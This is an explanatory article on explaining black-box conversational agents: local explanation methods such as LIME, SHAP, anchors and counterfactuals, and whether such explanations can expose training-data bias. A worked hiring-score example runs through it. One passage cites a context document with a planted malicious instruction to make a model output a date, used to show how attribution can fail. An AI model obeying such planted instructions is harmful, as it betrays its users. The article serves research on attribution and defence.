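# Explaining black-box conversational agents: local explanations and the detection of training-data bias

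## Conversational agents, black boxes and the argument about explanation

A conversational agent is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or speech. Booking systems, museum guides, phone voice assistants and general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT are all examples. The most capable agents run on large neural networks, and nobody can tell from inspecting such a network why it produced one reply rather than another. Researchers have responded with explanation methods, which are procedures for working out after the fact what drove a particular output. Researchers still disagree about whether an explanation of one reply holds for any other, and whether such explanations help developers find, before release, the biases a network has picked up from its training text.

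In *Conversational Agents*, a survey of the field, Wahde and Virgolin (2022) were pessimistic about both questions. Their argument makes several claims in a single paragraph, and each could be true or false separately. It rests on a contrast between agents whose rules a person can read and agents that have no such rules.

### Scripted agents and neural agents

The first conversational agent, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum released in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by matching the user's sentence against a list of patterns. Wahde and Virgolin give a simple example in which a pattern matches any sentence made up of "I'm" and one other word, and the rule returns "I'm sorry to hear that you are" followed by that word. The reply suits a user who types "I'm depressed", but the rule alone would produce the same sympathetic reply to "I'm delighted". Many later chatbots work in the same way on a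 larger scale, often using AIML, a markup language for writing pairs of patterns and replies.

Agents that carry out tasks need more structure. A frame-based agent for booking flights has a form with slots for the departure city, arrival city, date and time. Each slot has its own question, and the agent keeps asking until the user has filled them all, in any order.

A programmer who wonders why a rule-based agent gave a particular reply can point to the rule that produced it. The same rule determines how the agent responds to every other input that matches its pattern, so explaining one reply also explains a whole class of replies.

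A neural agent has no such rule. The program turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. The network then gives a probability for each possible next word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The arithmetic depends on the network's weights, numbers that training adjusts until the network predicts its training text well. *The five Is*, an earlier position paper by Wahde and Virgolin (2021), mentions GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. No single weight corresponds to a rule about refunds or flights, and the weights produce a reply only in combination.

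In the 2022 survey, Wahde and Virgolin call the two sorts interpretable systems and black box systems. In their usage, an interpretable system need not be simple, and it can use machine learning, which can also produce readable rules. The line between the two sorts is not sharp. Some dialogue systems keep a probability distribution over what the user might want, which makes them harder to follow than a form with slots but still far from opaque. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) caution in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a claim of inherent interpretability has to be checked. Some researchers had assumed that attention, the scores by which a network weighs the other words in a sentence, was inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

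### Three kinds of opacity

People call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from those that are proprietary, and notes that some are both.

A model can be too complex to follow even when everything about it is public. Anyone can download an open-weight language model and inspect every weight without learning why it recommended one hotel over another. Openness still helps because, as Rudin points out, researchers know the model's form and input variables and can try to analyse its parts.

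A company can also withhold the weights. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin has evidence that the formula is not complicated, and reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. COMPAS is a black box because it is a trade secret. The workings of commercial conversational agents are usually both secret and complex, but anybody can send the agents messages and study the replies, which the owner of a secret formula may not allow. Text-only access means access to the replies alone, without probabilities, weights or training data.

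Finally, the developer may not disclose the training data. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, observed that developers often did not publish the precise data they had used, so someone who saw only the finished model might never learn that the data were skewed. This can happen even when the weights are public. Disclosing the data does not fully solve the problem, because a person cannot read hundreds of billions of words. Wahde and Virgolin (2021) call a quality check on such data nearly impossible.

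How opaque a model is depends on who examines it. Engineers at the company that built an agent have its weights and data, so only the model's complexity and the volume of data limit their understanding. The company may also keep the weights or data secret from an outside auditor.

### Local and global, faithful and plausible

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) draws the broadest distinction, between explanation by design, in which the model itself is readable, and post hoc explanation, in which someone afterwards produces an account of a model that is not readable.

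Post hoc explanations differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for a single reply. If a shop's agent refuses a refund to a customer who mentions having opened the box, a local explanation could be that mentioning the opened box made refusal more likely. A global explanation describes how the agent behaves over all its inputs, or over a stated class of them, for instance by listing every condition under which it refuses refunds.

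Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, put the difference formally. Let *b* be the black box and *b(x)* its output for the input *x*. To explain the model globally is to find a readable predictor *c*, such as a decision tree or a list of rules, that imitates *b* across the board. To explain one outcome, *c* has to supply only the reasons for *b(x)*. The usual measure of success is fidelity, which one can compute as the share of test inputs on which the two agree:

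fidelity = (number of inputs *x* with *c(x)* = *b(x)*) / (number of inputs tested)

These definitions come from work on classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list. An agent returns free text, so anyone computing such a score for it must first decide which replies count as the same.

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) uses "local" to mean the behaviour of the black box in the neighbourhood of one instance, which includes inputs that differ slightly from the original. The definition does not specify how large the neighbourhood is or what counts as a slight difference when the input is a sentence.

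Fidelity measures how closely an explanation reproduces a model's outputs. Faithfulness is stricter, because it requires the explanation to match what drove those outputs. Rudin shows that an explanation can have fidelity without being faithful. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race, and in the data Rudin worked with, both are correlated with race. A stand-in model could therefore reproduce many of the predictions with the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black. It would score well on fidelity but would be unfaithful, since the original model does not use race.

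Faithfulness is also easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation sounds to people. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a second component, trained on explanations written by humans, generates a text to justify the model's decision. The text will tend to be persuasive, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the model decided. They also imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with the tool because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, but the highlights would not show how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot measure faithfulness by judging an explanation's quality, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat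 faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation is an approximation that loses information and no method can be perfectly faithful.

### Two senses of bias

Danks and London use "bias" to mean any deviation from a standard, an older and more neutral sense than the everyday one, in which a bias is a fault. Whether something is biased therefore depends on the standard used. When they wrote, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the United States and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are biased relative to the statistical standard of the whole population. Whether either shows a moral bias depends on further facts and on how one thinks jobs ought to be distributed. The two standards can even conflict. For example, a developer might deliberately train a health-care model on data that misrepresent the present population, so that its decisions do not prolong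 an existing injustice.

Bias is easier to measure in the descriptive sense, in which an agent is biased if some attribute of the input systematically shifts its outputs. This definition covers an agent that answers Spanish questions in Spanish, which is unobjectionable, and one that gives less detailed medical advice to people with certain surnames, which most people would call unfair. Unfairness is bias in the normative sense, and measurement alone cannot establish it. The US standards agency NIST likewise warns in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that a statistical definition does not capture the full range of risks.

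Training-data bias is bias that a model acquires from patterns in its data. Guidotti and colleagues cite a Princeton study of large bodies of text, which found that names associated with black people occurred closer to unpleasant words than names associated with white people did. A model that learns from such text can pick up the association without anyone intending it. A program need not be opaque to cause this sort of harm, however. The same survey describes a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used in the 1970s and 1980s to screen applicants. It had no field for ethnicity, but it inferred ethnicity and sex from surnames and places of birth and marked down minorities and women.

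### The argument in four premises

Wahde and Virgolin make their argument while discussing how to evaluate an agent's effects on society, with health care as the main example. They warn developers against relying on explanation methods to judge whether a black-box agent is safe, and for high-stakes decisions they favour agents built to be readable. Set out step by step, the argument has four premises:

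1. An explanation of a black-box agent covers only the event that it explains.
2. The agent may therefore react differently to another event that looks similar.
3. Spotting biases hidden in the training data depends on understanding the components that the agent learned from those data.
4. Without that understanding, harmful biases are harder to find before release.

Premise 1 is hedged in the original, where explanations can "in general" only be specific to one event. In the 2021 paper, the premise is slightly different: explanations of such systems generally do not predict anything, and people have to produce them case by case. Both versions conflict with the existence of global explanations, many of which Guidotti and colleagues review, so the premise can be true only if global methods fail on conversational agents. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*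 (2018) indicates how they might fail. Rule sets meant to be a readable imitation of a whole black box are often inaccurate or too simple, and otherwise tend to be too complex to read. Premise 1 is also narrower than the usual meaning of "local", which includes a neighbourhood around the event. The premise is true only if that neighbourhood shrinks to the single event, or at least if nobody can tell how far it extends.

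Premise 2 would be true if some inputs that people regard as alike drew materially different replies from the agent. For example, it might grant a refund to one customer and refuse it to the next; a difference in wording alone would not count. The agent would have to be responding to some difference that people overlook or think irrelevant. Such pairs of inputs would not be enough to justify the word "therefore", since an agent can be erratic whether or not anyone has explained it. Premise 2 can be read as a claim about the agent's behaviour or about what an explanation entitles people to expect. For it to follow from premise 1, the explanation of the first event must give no reliable warning about the second. Wahde and Virgolin here cite Rudin, who argues that every post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box superfluous.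 A safety case would also need to establish how often such pairs occur in ordinary use, or how easily a hostile user could find them.

Premise 3 moves from explanations to data. Wahde and Virgolin say that understanding the learned components is "key" to spotting bias, which could mean that it is the only way or just the best way. If it is the only way, every other method must fail, including inspecting the data and comparing the agent's replies to different people. If it is the best way, those methods may work, but they must miss biases that someone who understood the components would catch. Both readings assume that a bias in the data leaves a trace in the components and that someone who understood the components would recognise the trace as a bias. The St George's program suggests that this person might not recognise it, because a rule about surnames does not mention ethnicity.

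Premise 4 is true only if developers would find fewer of the harmful biases in a black-box agent before release, or need more time and money to find them, than in an interpretable agent that does the same task and learned from similar data. For this premise, Wahde and Virgolin cite Rudin, who thinks that bias can be much easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model, and a news story about an AI image database from which 600,000 pictures were removed after an art project exposed racist bias. Because the premise concerns the time before release, the people who matter most are the developers and anyone they give access. Secrecy about weights or data does not hinder the developers, so for them the extra difficulty would have to come from complexity.

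Premises 3 and 4 could be true even if the first two were false, since neither mentions explanations. The word "understanding" connects the two pairs, and Wahde and Virgolin do not say how much understanding is enough. If a large collection of local explanations amounted to understanding a learned component, post hoc methods might provide what premise 3 requires, even if each explanation covered a single event.

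## How one reply is explained from outside the model

A person who cannot follow how a model works can still change its input and see what happens to the output. Most local explanation methods do this systematically. They differ in which changes they make and how they turn the results into an explanation.

A small invented case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose an assistant screens job applications. It reads a short text about each candidate and computes a score:

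score = 0.1 + 0.3·degree + 0.5·experience − 0.6·experience·gap

Each word in the formula is 1 if the text mentions that thing and 0 otherwise. A "gap" is a period out of work, which lowers the score only when the text also mentions experience. Candidate A's text mentions a degree and experience but no gap, so A scores 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.9. The methods below use only texts and scores, but a reader can check their results against the formula.

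### Deleting one part at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out: remove one part of the input, run the model again and record how far the output falls. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, who describe a free software library of explanation methods, write the score of part *i* as

φᵢ = f(X) − f(X without i)

where *f* is the model's output and *X* the full input. Without the degree, A would score 0.6, so the degree gets 0.3. Without the experience, A would score 0.4, so experience gets 0.5. Two extra runs of the model are enough.

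Leave-one-out fails when either of two parts of the input is enough to produce the reply. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked when the second season of the series *Andor* comes out. One passage in its context gives the date April 22, 2025, and another contains a malicious instruction to output that same date. With either passage deleted, the other still leads the model to give that date, so both may get scores close to zero.

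### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for classifiers, deletes several parts at once. For a text it works as follows:

1. Split the input into parts that a person can understand, such as words, and mark each as present or absent.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts missing, and run the model on every copy.
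3. Give each copy *z* a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original *x*: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear formula *g* to the results by making the weighted error Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible, while allowing only a few parts to have a coefficient other than zero.

LIME's coefficients are its explanation. Candidate A's full text scores 0.9, experience alone 0.6, the degree alone 0.4, and the text with neither 0.1. The formula 0.1 + 0.3·degree + 0.5·experience fits all four scores exactly, so LIME gives the degree 0.3 and experience 0.5, the same values as leave-one-out, however it weights the four versions.

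Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the words that most influenced the classification included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

The method has two weaknesses. First, the model's behaviour may be so far from linear, even close to the input, that no linear formula describes it faithfully, though the user can measure how well the formula fits the copies. Second, some behaviour does not depend on whether a particular part of the input is present. For example, a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, so hiding patches of it will not reveal the reason.

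LIME complicates Wahde and Virgolin's first premise, that an explanation covers only the event it explains, because its coefficients summarise thousands of runs on other inputs. But those inputs are all candidate A's own text with pieces missing, not other candidates' applications.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explanation method SHAP on them. The parts of the input are the players and the model's output is the payout. For an input with *n* parts, part *i* gets

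φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other parts, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of parts in it. The second bracket is what part *i* adds to the output when the parts in *S* are already there. The first bracket weights that amount by the share of all orderings in which exactly those parts come before *i*. Adding the parts one by one in every possible order and averaging what *i* adds gives the same number.

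Candidate A has two parts, which can be added in either order. If the degree comes first, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and then to 0.9. If experience comes first, it rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and then to 0.9. The degree adds 0.3 and experience adds 0.5 in both orders, so these are their Shapley values. Adding them to the starting score of 0.1 gives the full 0.9.

Averaging over orders also fixes the problem in the *Andor* example. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of the two passages is present and 0 otherwise. Whichever passage comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of ½.

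Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores for the parts of the input, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output (local accuracy). A part that is missing from the input must get a score of zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever other parts are present, that part's score must not fall (consistency). They also showed that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights in place of its closeness weights. These weights are largest for copies in which nearly all the parts are present or nearly all are missing.

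The main difficulty is the amount of computation. The number of sets doubles with every added part, reaching 32,768 for 15 parts and more than a billion for 30, so software usually samples only some of the orderings. Wang and colleagues report that the estimates are poor with few orderings and take a lot of computation with many, especially for long texts. They also point out that averaging can hide an important part. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" may help a model conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie only when "Bob is taller than Charlie" is already present, so every ordering in which "Bob is taller than Charlie" comes later lowers the first sentence's score.

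### Anchors and counterfactuals

A linear explanation doesn't show where it stops being valid. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates this with a program that judges whether film reviews are positive. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive score. In "not good", the same word makes the review negative, so a reader who applied the first explanation there might predict the wrong result.

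An anchor is an if-then rule meant to avoid this mistake. The rule must hold for the input at hand, and the model must give the same output for altered inputs that also satisfy the rule with a probability of at least 0.95. For the film review, the anchor is that the words "not" and "bad" both appear. To find an anchor, the program starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that makes it most precise, running the model on fresh samples until the rule meets the threshold with high statistical confidence. If several rules pass, the program selects the one with the widest coverage, which is the share of altered inputs the rule applies to.

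Suppose the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 0.5. "The text mentions experience" is then an anchor for candidate A, because A scores 0.6 or 0.9, depending on whether the text mentions the degree, and both scores are high enough for an interview. But this result depends on how the program alters the text. If it also inserted a gap into one in ten of the copies that mention experience, the copies with a gap would score at most 0.3, and the rule's precision would fall to 0.9. Adding the degree to the rule would not raise the precision, and A's text contains nothing else to add.

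Still, Ribeiro and colleagues found in a user study that people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately, and with less effort, from anchors than from linear explanations, which are lists of scores. Anchors can also expose strange behaviour. When a program that answers questions about pictures was given a photograph of a dog, the anchor for one of its answers was the single word "What". The program replied "dog" even to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

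A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Formally, the explanation lists some variables, their actual values, and other values that would have changed the outcome if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. The applicant learns what to contest or improve, and the bank does not have to disclose its formula.

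There are at least two counterfactuals for candidate A. A would score 0.4 without the experience and 0.3 with a gap added, and would miss the interview in either case. Each counterfactual changes a single item, so the size of the change can't determine which one to report. Wachter and colleagues accept that several counterfactuals may be needed, and suggest considering which facts a person can change. A's text contains no gap, so deleting parts of it could never have produced the second counterfactual, and somebody has to think of adding one.

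### From a score to a reply

All these methods need a number or a label that can change, and a conversational agent returns sentences. Even a harmless question such as "How are you today?" has many acceptable answers. Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, offered an early solution for dialogue, called LERG. Instead of the model's own reply, they explained the reply that a human had given in the same conversation, by measuring how probable the model found it. LERG removes parts of the user's message and records how the probability of each word in the human reply changes. Its result is a grid of scores, one for every pair of message word and reply word. One version fits a linear formula, like LIME. Another averages differences in the style of a Shapley value:

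Φᵢⱼ = average over S of [ log P(yⱼ | S ∪ {xᵢ}) − log P(yⱼ | S) ]

Here xᵢ is a word of the message, yⱼ a word of the reply and *S* a selection of the other message words. The probabilities also depend on the earlier words of the reply.

Tuan and colleagues tested LERG on two language models fine-tuned on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. Removing the highest-scoring words should make the human reply much less probable, while keeping only those words should preserve most of its probability. The Shapley-style version beat the closest existing method by 12.8% on removal and 5.1% on keeping, and the linear version beat LIME by 2.2% and 3.4%.

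In a test of LERG, crowd workers saw only the top fifth of the words in a message and tried to pick the human reply from four candidates. They chose correctly 56% of the time with LERG's Shapley-style version, 46% with LIME, 36% with words picked at random and 35% with words picked by the model's attention scores. The highlighted words therefore carry information about what a human would answer, but the test does not establish that they drove the model. LERG is of limited use to a customer who wants to know why an agent gave a particular reply, because it explains a reply that the agent may never have given and it needs the model's probabilities.

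Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, explain the model's own output. Their framework, MExGen, uses what they call a scalarizer, a function that turns a text into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, the scalarizer is

S(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

where y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens (words or word fragments) of the original reply and *x* is an altered input. The reply stays fixed. The formula measures how probable each of its tokens would have been if the model had received *x* instead, and averages the logarithms. Deleting an important sentence should make the original reply less probable.

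When only the model's text is available, the model writes a new reply to each altered input, and the scalarizer measures how closely the new reply resembles the original. MExGen offers several ways to measure this similarity. One turns both replies into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures the angle between them. BERTScore matches the two replies token by token, taking context into account. BARTScore uses a second language model to estimate how probable the original reply is given the new one. Another method uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

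The choice of how to measure resemblance affects the explanation. When a summarisation model was used to measure it, the scores for parts of news articles had a similarity of about 0.61 to scores from the explained model's own probabilities, where 1 would mean the same pattern. On a question-answering task, the similarity was 0.78.

General resemblance between replies may also be the wrong thing to measure. "We can refund you" and "We cannot refund you" share most of their words but give the customer opposite answers. Ribeiro and colleagues note in *Anchors* that one can explain any function of a complex output. An auditor could therefore score a reply 1 if it grants the refund and 0 if it does not, and then explain the score.

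### Parts, replacements and cost

The user also has to decide what counts as a part. Miglani and colleagues use a prompt about Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. Deleting "Palm" leaves a city that does not exist, and a model's response to such a text may reveal little about how it handles normal ones. They recommend treating "Palm Coast" as one part and replacing it with another city, such as Seattle, so that the sentence still makes sense. The score then measures the effect of Palm Coast relative to its replacement. When the model had to continue the prompt with Dave's hobbies, the name "Dave" scored +0.47 for golfing and −0.45 for cooking, and both scores depend on which names replaced it.

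Explaining a long input word by word takes a lot of computation. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) computes Shapley values first for whole documents, then for sentences in the documents that mattered, and finally for words in the sentences that mattered. Together with faster ways of running the model, this cut the time for word-level explanations from hours to minutes. An outsider with text-only access cannot use those faster ways of running the model, because they require control over how it computes.

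MExGen also goes from coarse to fine, first scoring sentences and then splitting up to three of the most important ones into phrases or words. Its leave-one-out version runs the model once per part. C-LIME, its variant of LIME, usually changes no more than three parts at a time and uses ten runs per part, whereas standard LIME uses thousands of runs regardless of length. Scoring the sentences of a 40-sentence text would take 40 runs with leave-one-out and 400 with C-LIME.

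Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summarisation, using 100 news articles each from XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and on question answering, using 200 SQuAD questions, each with a paragraph containing the answer. They deleted the parts of each text in order of their scores and measured how quickly the output changed. A larger area under the resulting curve means that the method had found parts that mattered more. The table gives that area for the first 20% of the text. L-SHAP is a version of Shapley values that needs less computation because it considers only neighbouring parts, and PartitionSHAP is the default text method of the SHAP software.

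| Texts and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

C-LIME came first or tied for first in four of the five rows. Leave-one-out, which needs the fewest runs, was not far behind on DistilBart and Flan-T5-Large. On Flan-UL2, which the researchers could reach only through an API (an interface for sending a model requests over a network), leave-one-out fell behind PartitionSHAP. These results are limited evidence about conversational agents because the models summarised articles or answered questions from a paragraph, and the largest had 20 billion weights. The test also deletes text, as the methods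 do, so it cannot show whether deletion was the right way to look for reasons.

In a separate study, 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations of ten summaries. More of them thought the model was explained well by scores based on BERTScore than by scores based on the model's probabilities (55% against 35% with C-LIME). Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that explanations may sometimes be no worse with text-only access, but acknowledge that the study measured participants' perceptions, and therefore plausibility rather than faithfulness.

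### Replies that vary from run to run

Many agents pick their words partly at random, so two replies to the same message can differ. If a reply changes after someone deletes a word from the message, the deletion may not be the cause.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, measure how much each word in a prompt matters by comparing groups of replies. They collect many replies to the original prompt, swap one word for another with a similar meaning, and collect many more. The differences among replies to the original prompt show how much variation to expect from chance. If replies to the changed prompt differ from the original replies by clearly more than that, the word matters. The procedure gives each word an effect size and a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the word had no effect.

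This requires many runs. With 20 replies per version and five substitutes for each word, a 30-word prompt takes 3,000 replies on top of the original 20. When Rauba and colleagues ranked words by importance for seven language models, the rankings correlated weakly, at 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and at most 0.44 between any two models. The models may depend on different words, or some of the rankings may be noise, since correlations fluctuated when there were few samples.

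In a medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. A high p-value means only that these samples did not show an effect, and more replies might have shown one. The result therefore does not confirm that the model was stable, although Rauba and colleagues read it that way.

### Models behind an API and long conversations

Another way to run the model fewer times is to train a separate program that predicts the explanation. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, using only a model's prompts and replies. They first train a network to tell real pairs of prompt and reply from mismatched ones, including pairs in which only part of the prompt or reply belongs. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen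 sentence of the reply, while leaving out as little as possible that also fits. Once trained for a particular model, the second network can produce an explanation without further replies from that model.

The saving comes with weaker evidence. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal. A sentence can fit a reply well even if the model would have written the same reply without it. The partial mismatches in training should discourage the network from merely matching topics, but only a test on the model itself can confirm that a selected sentence affected the reply.

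Conversations raise a further problem, because an agent's latest reply often depends on something it wrote earlier. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that tells a traveller that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim is based on the traveller's health, mentioned several turns earlier, and on an insurance entry in the booking record. An ordinary attribution method gave its highest score to the most recent message from the booking system, which confirmed the cancellation but did not mention insurance.

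Tokengeist traces such claims backwards. It applies an existing attribution method to the claim, selects up to three earlier turns and repeats the process for any that the agent wrote. If a turn came from a tool such as a booking system, the trace continues from the agent's request to that tool. It stops at user messages or the operator's instructions. Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,970 passages from 685 conversations, using four open-weight models. The full trace found 82–94% of the original sources, compared with 11–38% for a single pass. However, language models produced the reference answers, and three of the researchers checked the original version of those answers for only 100 passages.

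When an agent is available only through an API, a different, open model processes the transcript, as one did for GPT-4.1's conversations. The trace shows where the information in a reply could have come from. It is weaker evidence about what caused GPT-4.1's replies, because nobody examined GPT-4.1's own computations.

*LOTAPO* (2026) applies leave-one-out to whole turns in a series of web searches. It replaces one search and its results with a placeholder, keeps everything that followed, and measures how much less probable the correct answer becomes. An early result may therefore get a low score if a later turn repeats it, for the same reason as the passages about *Andor*.

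### What an attribution leaves out

A score for part of an input comes from a comparison, so it depends on what replaced that part, which other parts were also missing, and which number represented the reply. This is one reason two methods can give the same part different scores for the same reply.

An attribution also scores only the input, and often only part of it. Operators commonly place hidden instructions before the user's message, and an outsider who cannot see them cannot delete them to test their effect. If those instructions caused a refusal, the scores will still show which of the user's words mattered, but not that they mattered because of the instructions. The scores also do not show where the model learned to respond to a word.

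For candidate A, all the scores are correct. The degree gets 0.3 and experience gets 0.5, which together with the starting score of 0.1 add up to A's result. A's text does not mention a gap, so SHAP's missingness condition requires that a gap get zero. But the formula does penalize a gap when the applicant has experience. Another applicant with the same degree and experience who honestly mentioned a year out of work would score 0.3 and lose the interview.

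## Why similar cases can get different replies and different explanations

Candidate B is the applicant who mentions the year out of work. B's text is otherwise identical to A's, but mentioning the gap lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, so B does not get the interview. The table shows how leave-one-out and Shapley values explain the two scores.

| Part of the text | A, either method | B, Shapley values | B, leave-one-out |
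|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Experience | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Gap | 0 (not in the text) | −0.3 | −0.6 |

For B, experience adds 0.5 if the gap is not already present, but subtracts 0.1 if it is, because it then triggers the penalty of 0.6. Each situation occurs in half of all orderings, so the Shapley value is (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = +0.2. Leave-one-out uses only the full text, which includes the gap, and gives −0.1.

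The two methods therefore disagree on whether experience helped B, although neither is wrong. B would have scored 0.4 without the experience, as the leave-one-out score implies, but experience still raises the score on average over all orderings.

A's explanation contained no sign of any of this. A recruiter who used A's scores to predict B's result would have expected another 0.9. Wahde and Virgolin warn that a black-box agent may not react alike to two events that people have "deemed to be similar", and this happens in the example even though every explanation in it is exact.

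Explanations can differ even when the agent treats two similar cases the same way. Suppose a shop's agent refuses refunds to two customers with nearly identical requests, and an explanation tool highlights the opened box for one and the purchase date for the other. The agent may have relied on different details in each case, or the tool may be unreliable. Four causes can produce such differences, and each requires a different check.

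| Cause | What differs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven model | The model gives the same feature a different weight in each case | Change one feature at a time in both cases and compare the outputs |
| Unstable explainer | The explanation method's random choices, or its overreaction to small changes | Explain the same output of the same model again |
| Chance in training or replying | The weights after retraining, or the words the agent happens to pick | Retrain the model, or send the same message many times |
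| Different methods | The quantity that each method measures | Apply one method to both cases |

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, uses "continuity" to mean that similar cases get similar explanations, and "consistency" to mean that repeated runs on one case give the same explanation. It sorts the published tests into 41 groups, only two of which mainly concern consistency. It also points out that a person who sees an unexpected explanation cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

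### Measuring stability

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, gave it a formula based on Lipschitz continuity, a mathematical limit on how fast a function can change. If *e(x)* is the list of scores that explains the output for input *x*, then

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

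The double bars stand for distance, and ε is the maximum distance at which an input still counts as a neighbour. The formula finds the neighbour whose explanation differs most from that of *x*, relative to the distance between the two inputs. A value of zero means the explanation is the same for every neighbour, and larger values mean less stability. No particular value is ideal, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the measure only to compare methods.

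Candidates A and B differ in one part of the text, which can count as a distance of 1. Their Shapley values differ by 0, 0.3 and 0.3, so the distance between the explanations is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42. Leave-one-out gives a distance of about 0.85, so by this measure it is half as stable as Shapley values for this pair, although both methods describe the formula correctly.

The original formula suits inputs that can change by tiny amounts, such as the brightness of a pixel. For other inputs, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola offer a weaker version that compares *x* only with nearby examples in an existing dataset.

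In their experiments, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a simple linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. The researchers also altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the change was mostly invisible. An image classifier gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it, but the map of the most influential pixels looked remarkably different. A companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), found that most of the explanation methods it compared were unstable even when the model was stable.

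### The same answer for different reasons

A model may reach almost the same output for two similar texts in different ways. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) objects that researchers had blamed explanation methods when explanations changed, though the model's reasoning may have changed too. A classifier with two labels reduces a long calculation to a single choice, so even if it reasoned at random, it would give two similar texts the same label half the time.

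To test this, they built a two-stage model whose reasons were visible without an explanation method. The first stage picks about 20% of the words in a film review, and the second uses only those words to decide whether the review is positive. If the first stage picks different words for two reviews, the decisions are based on different information.

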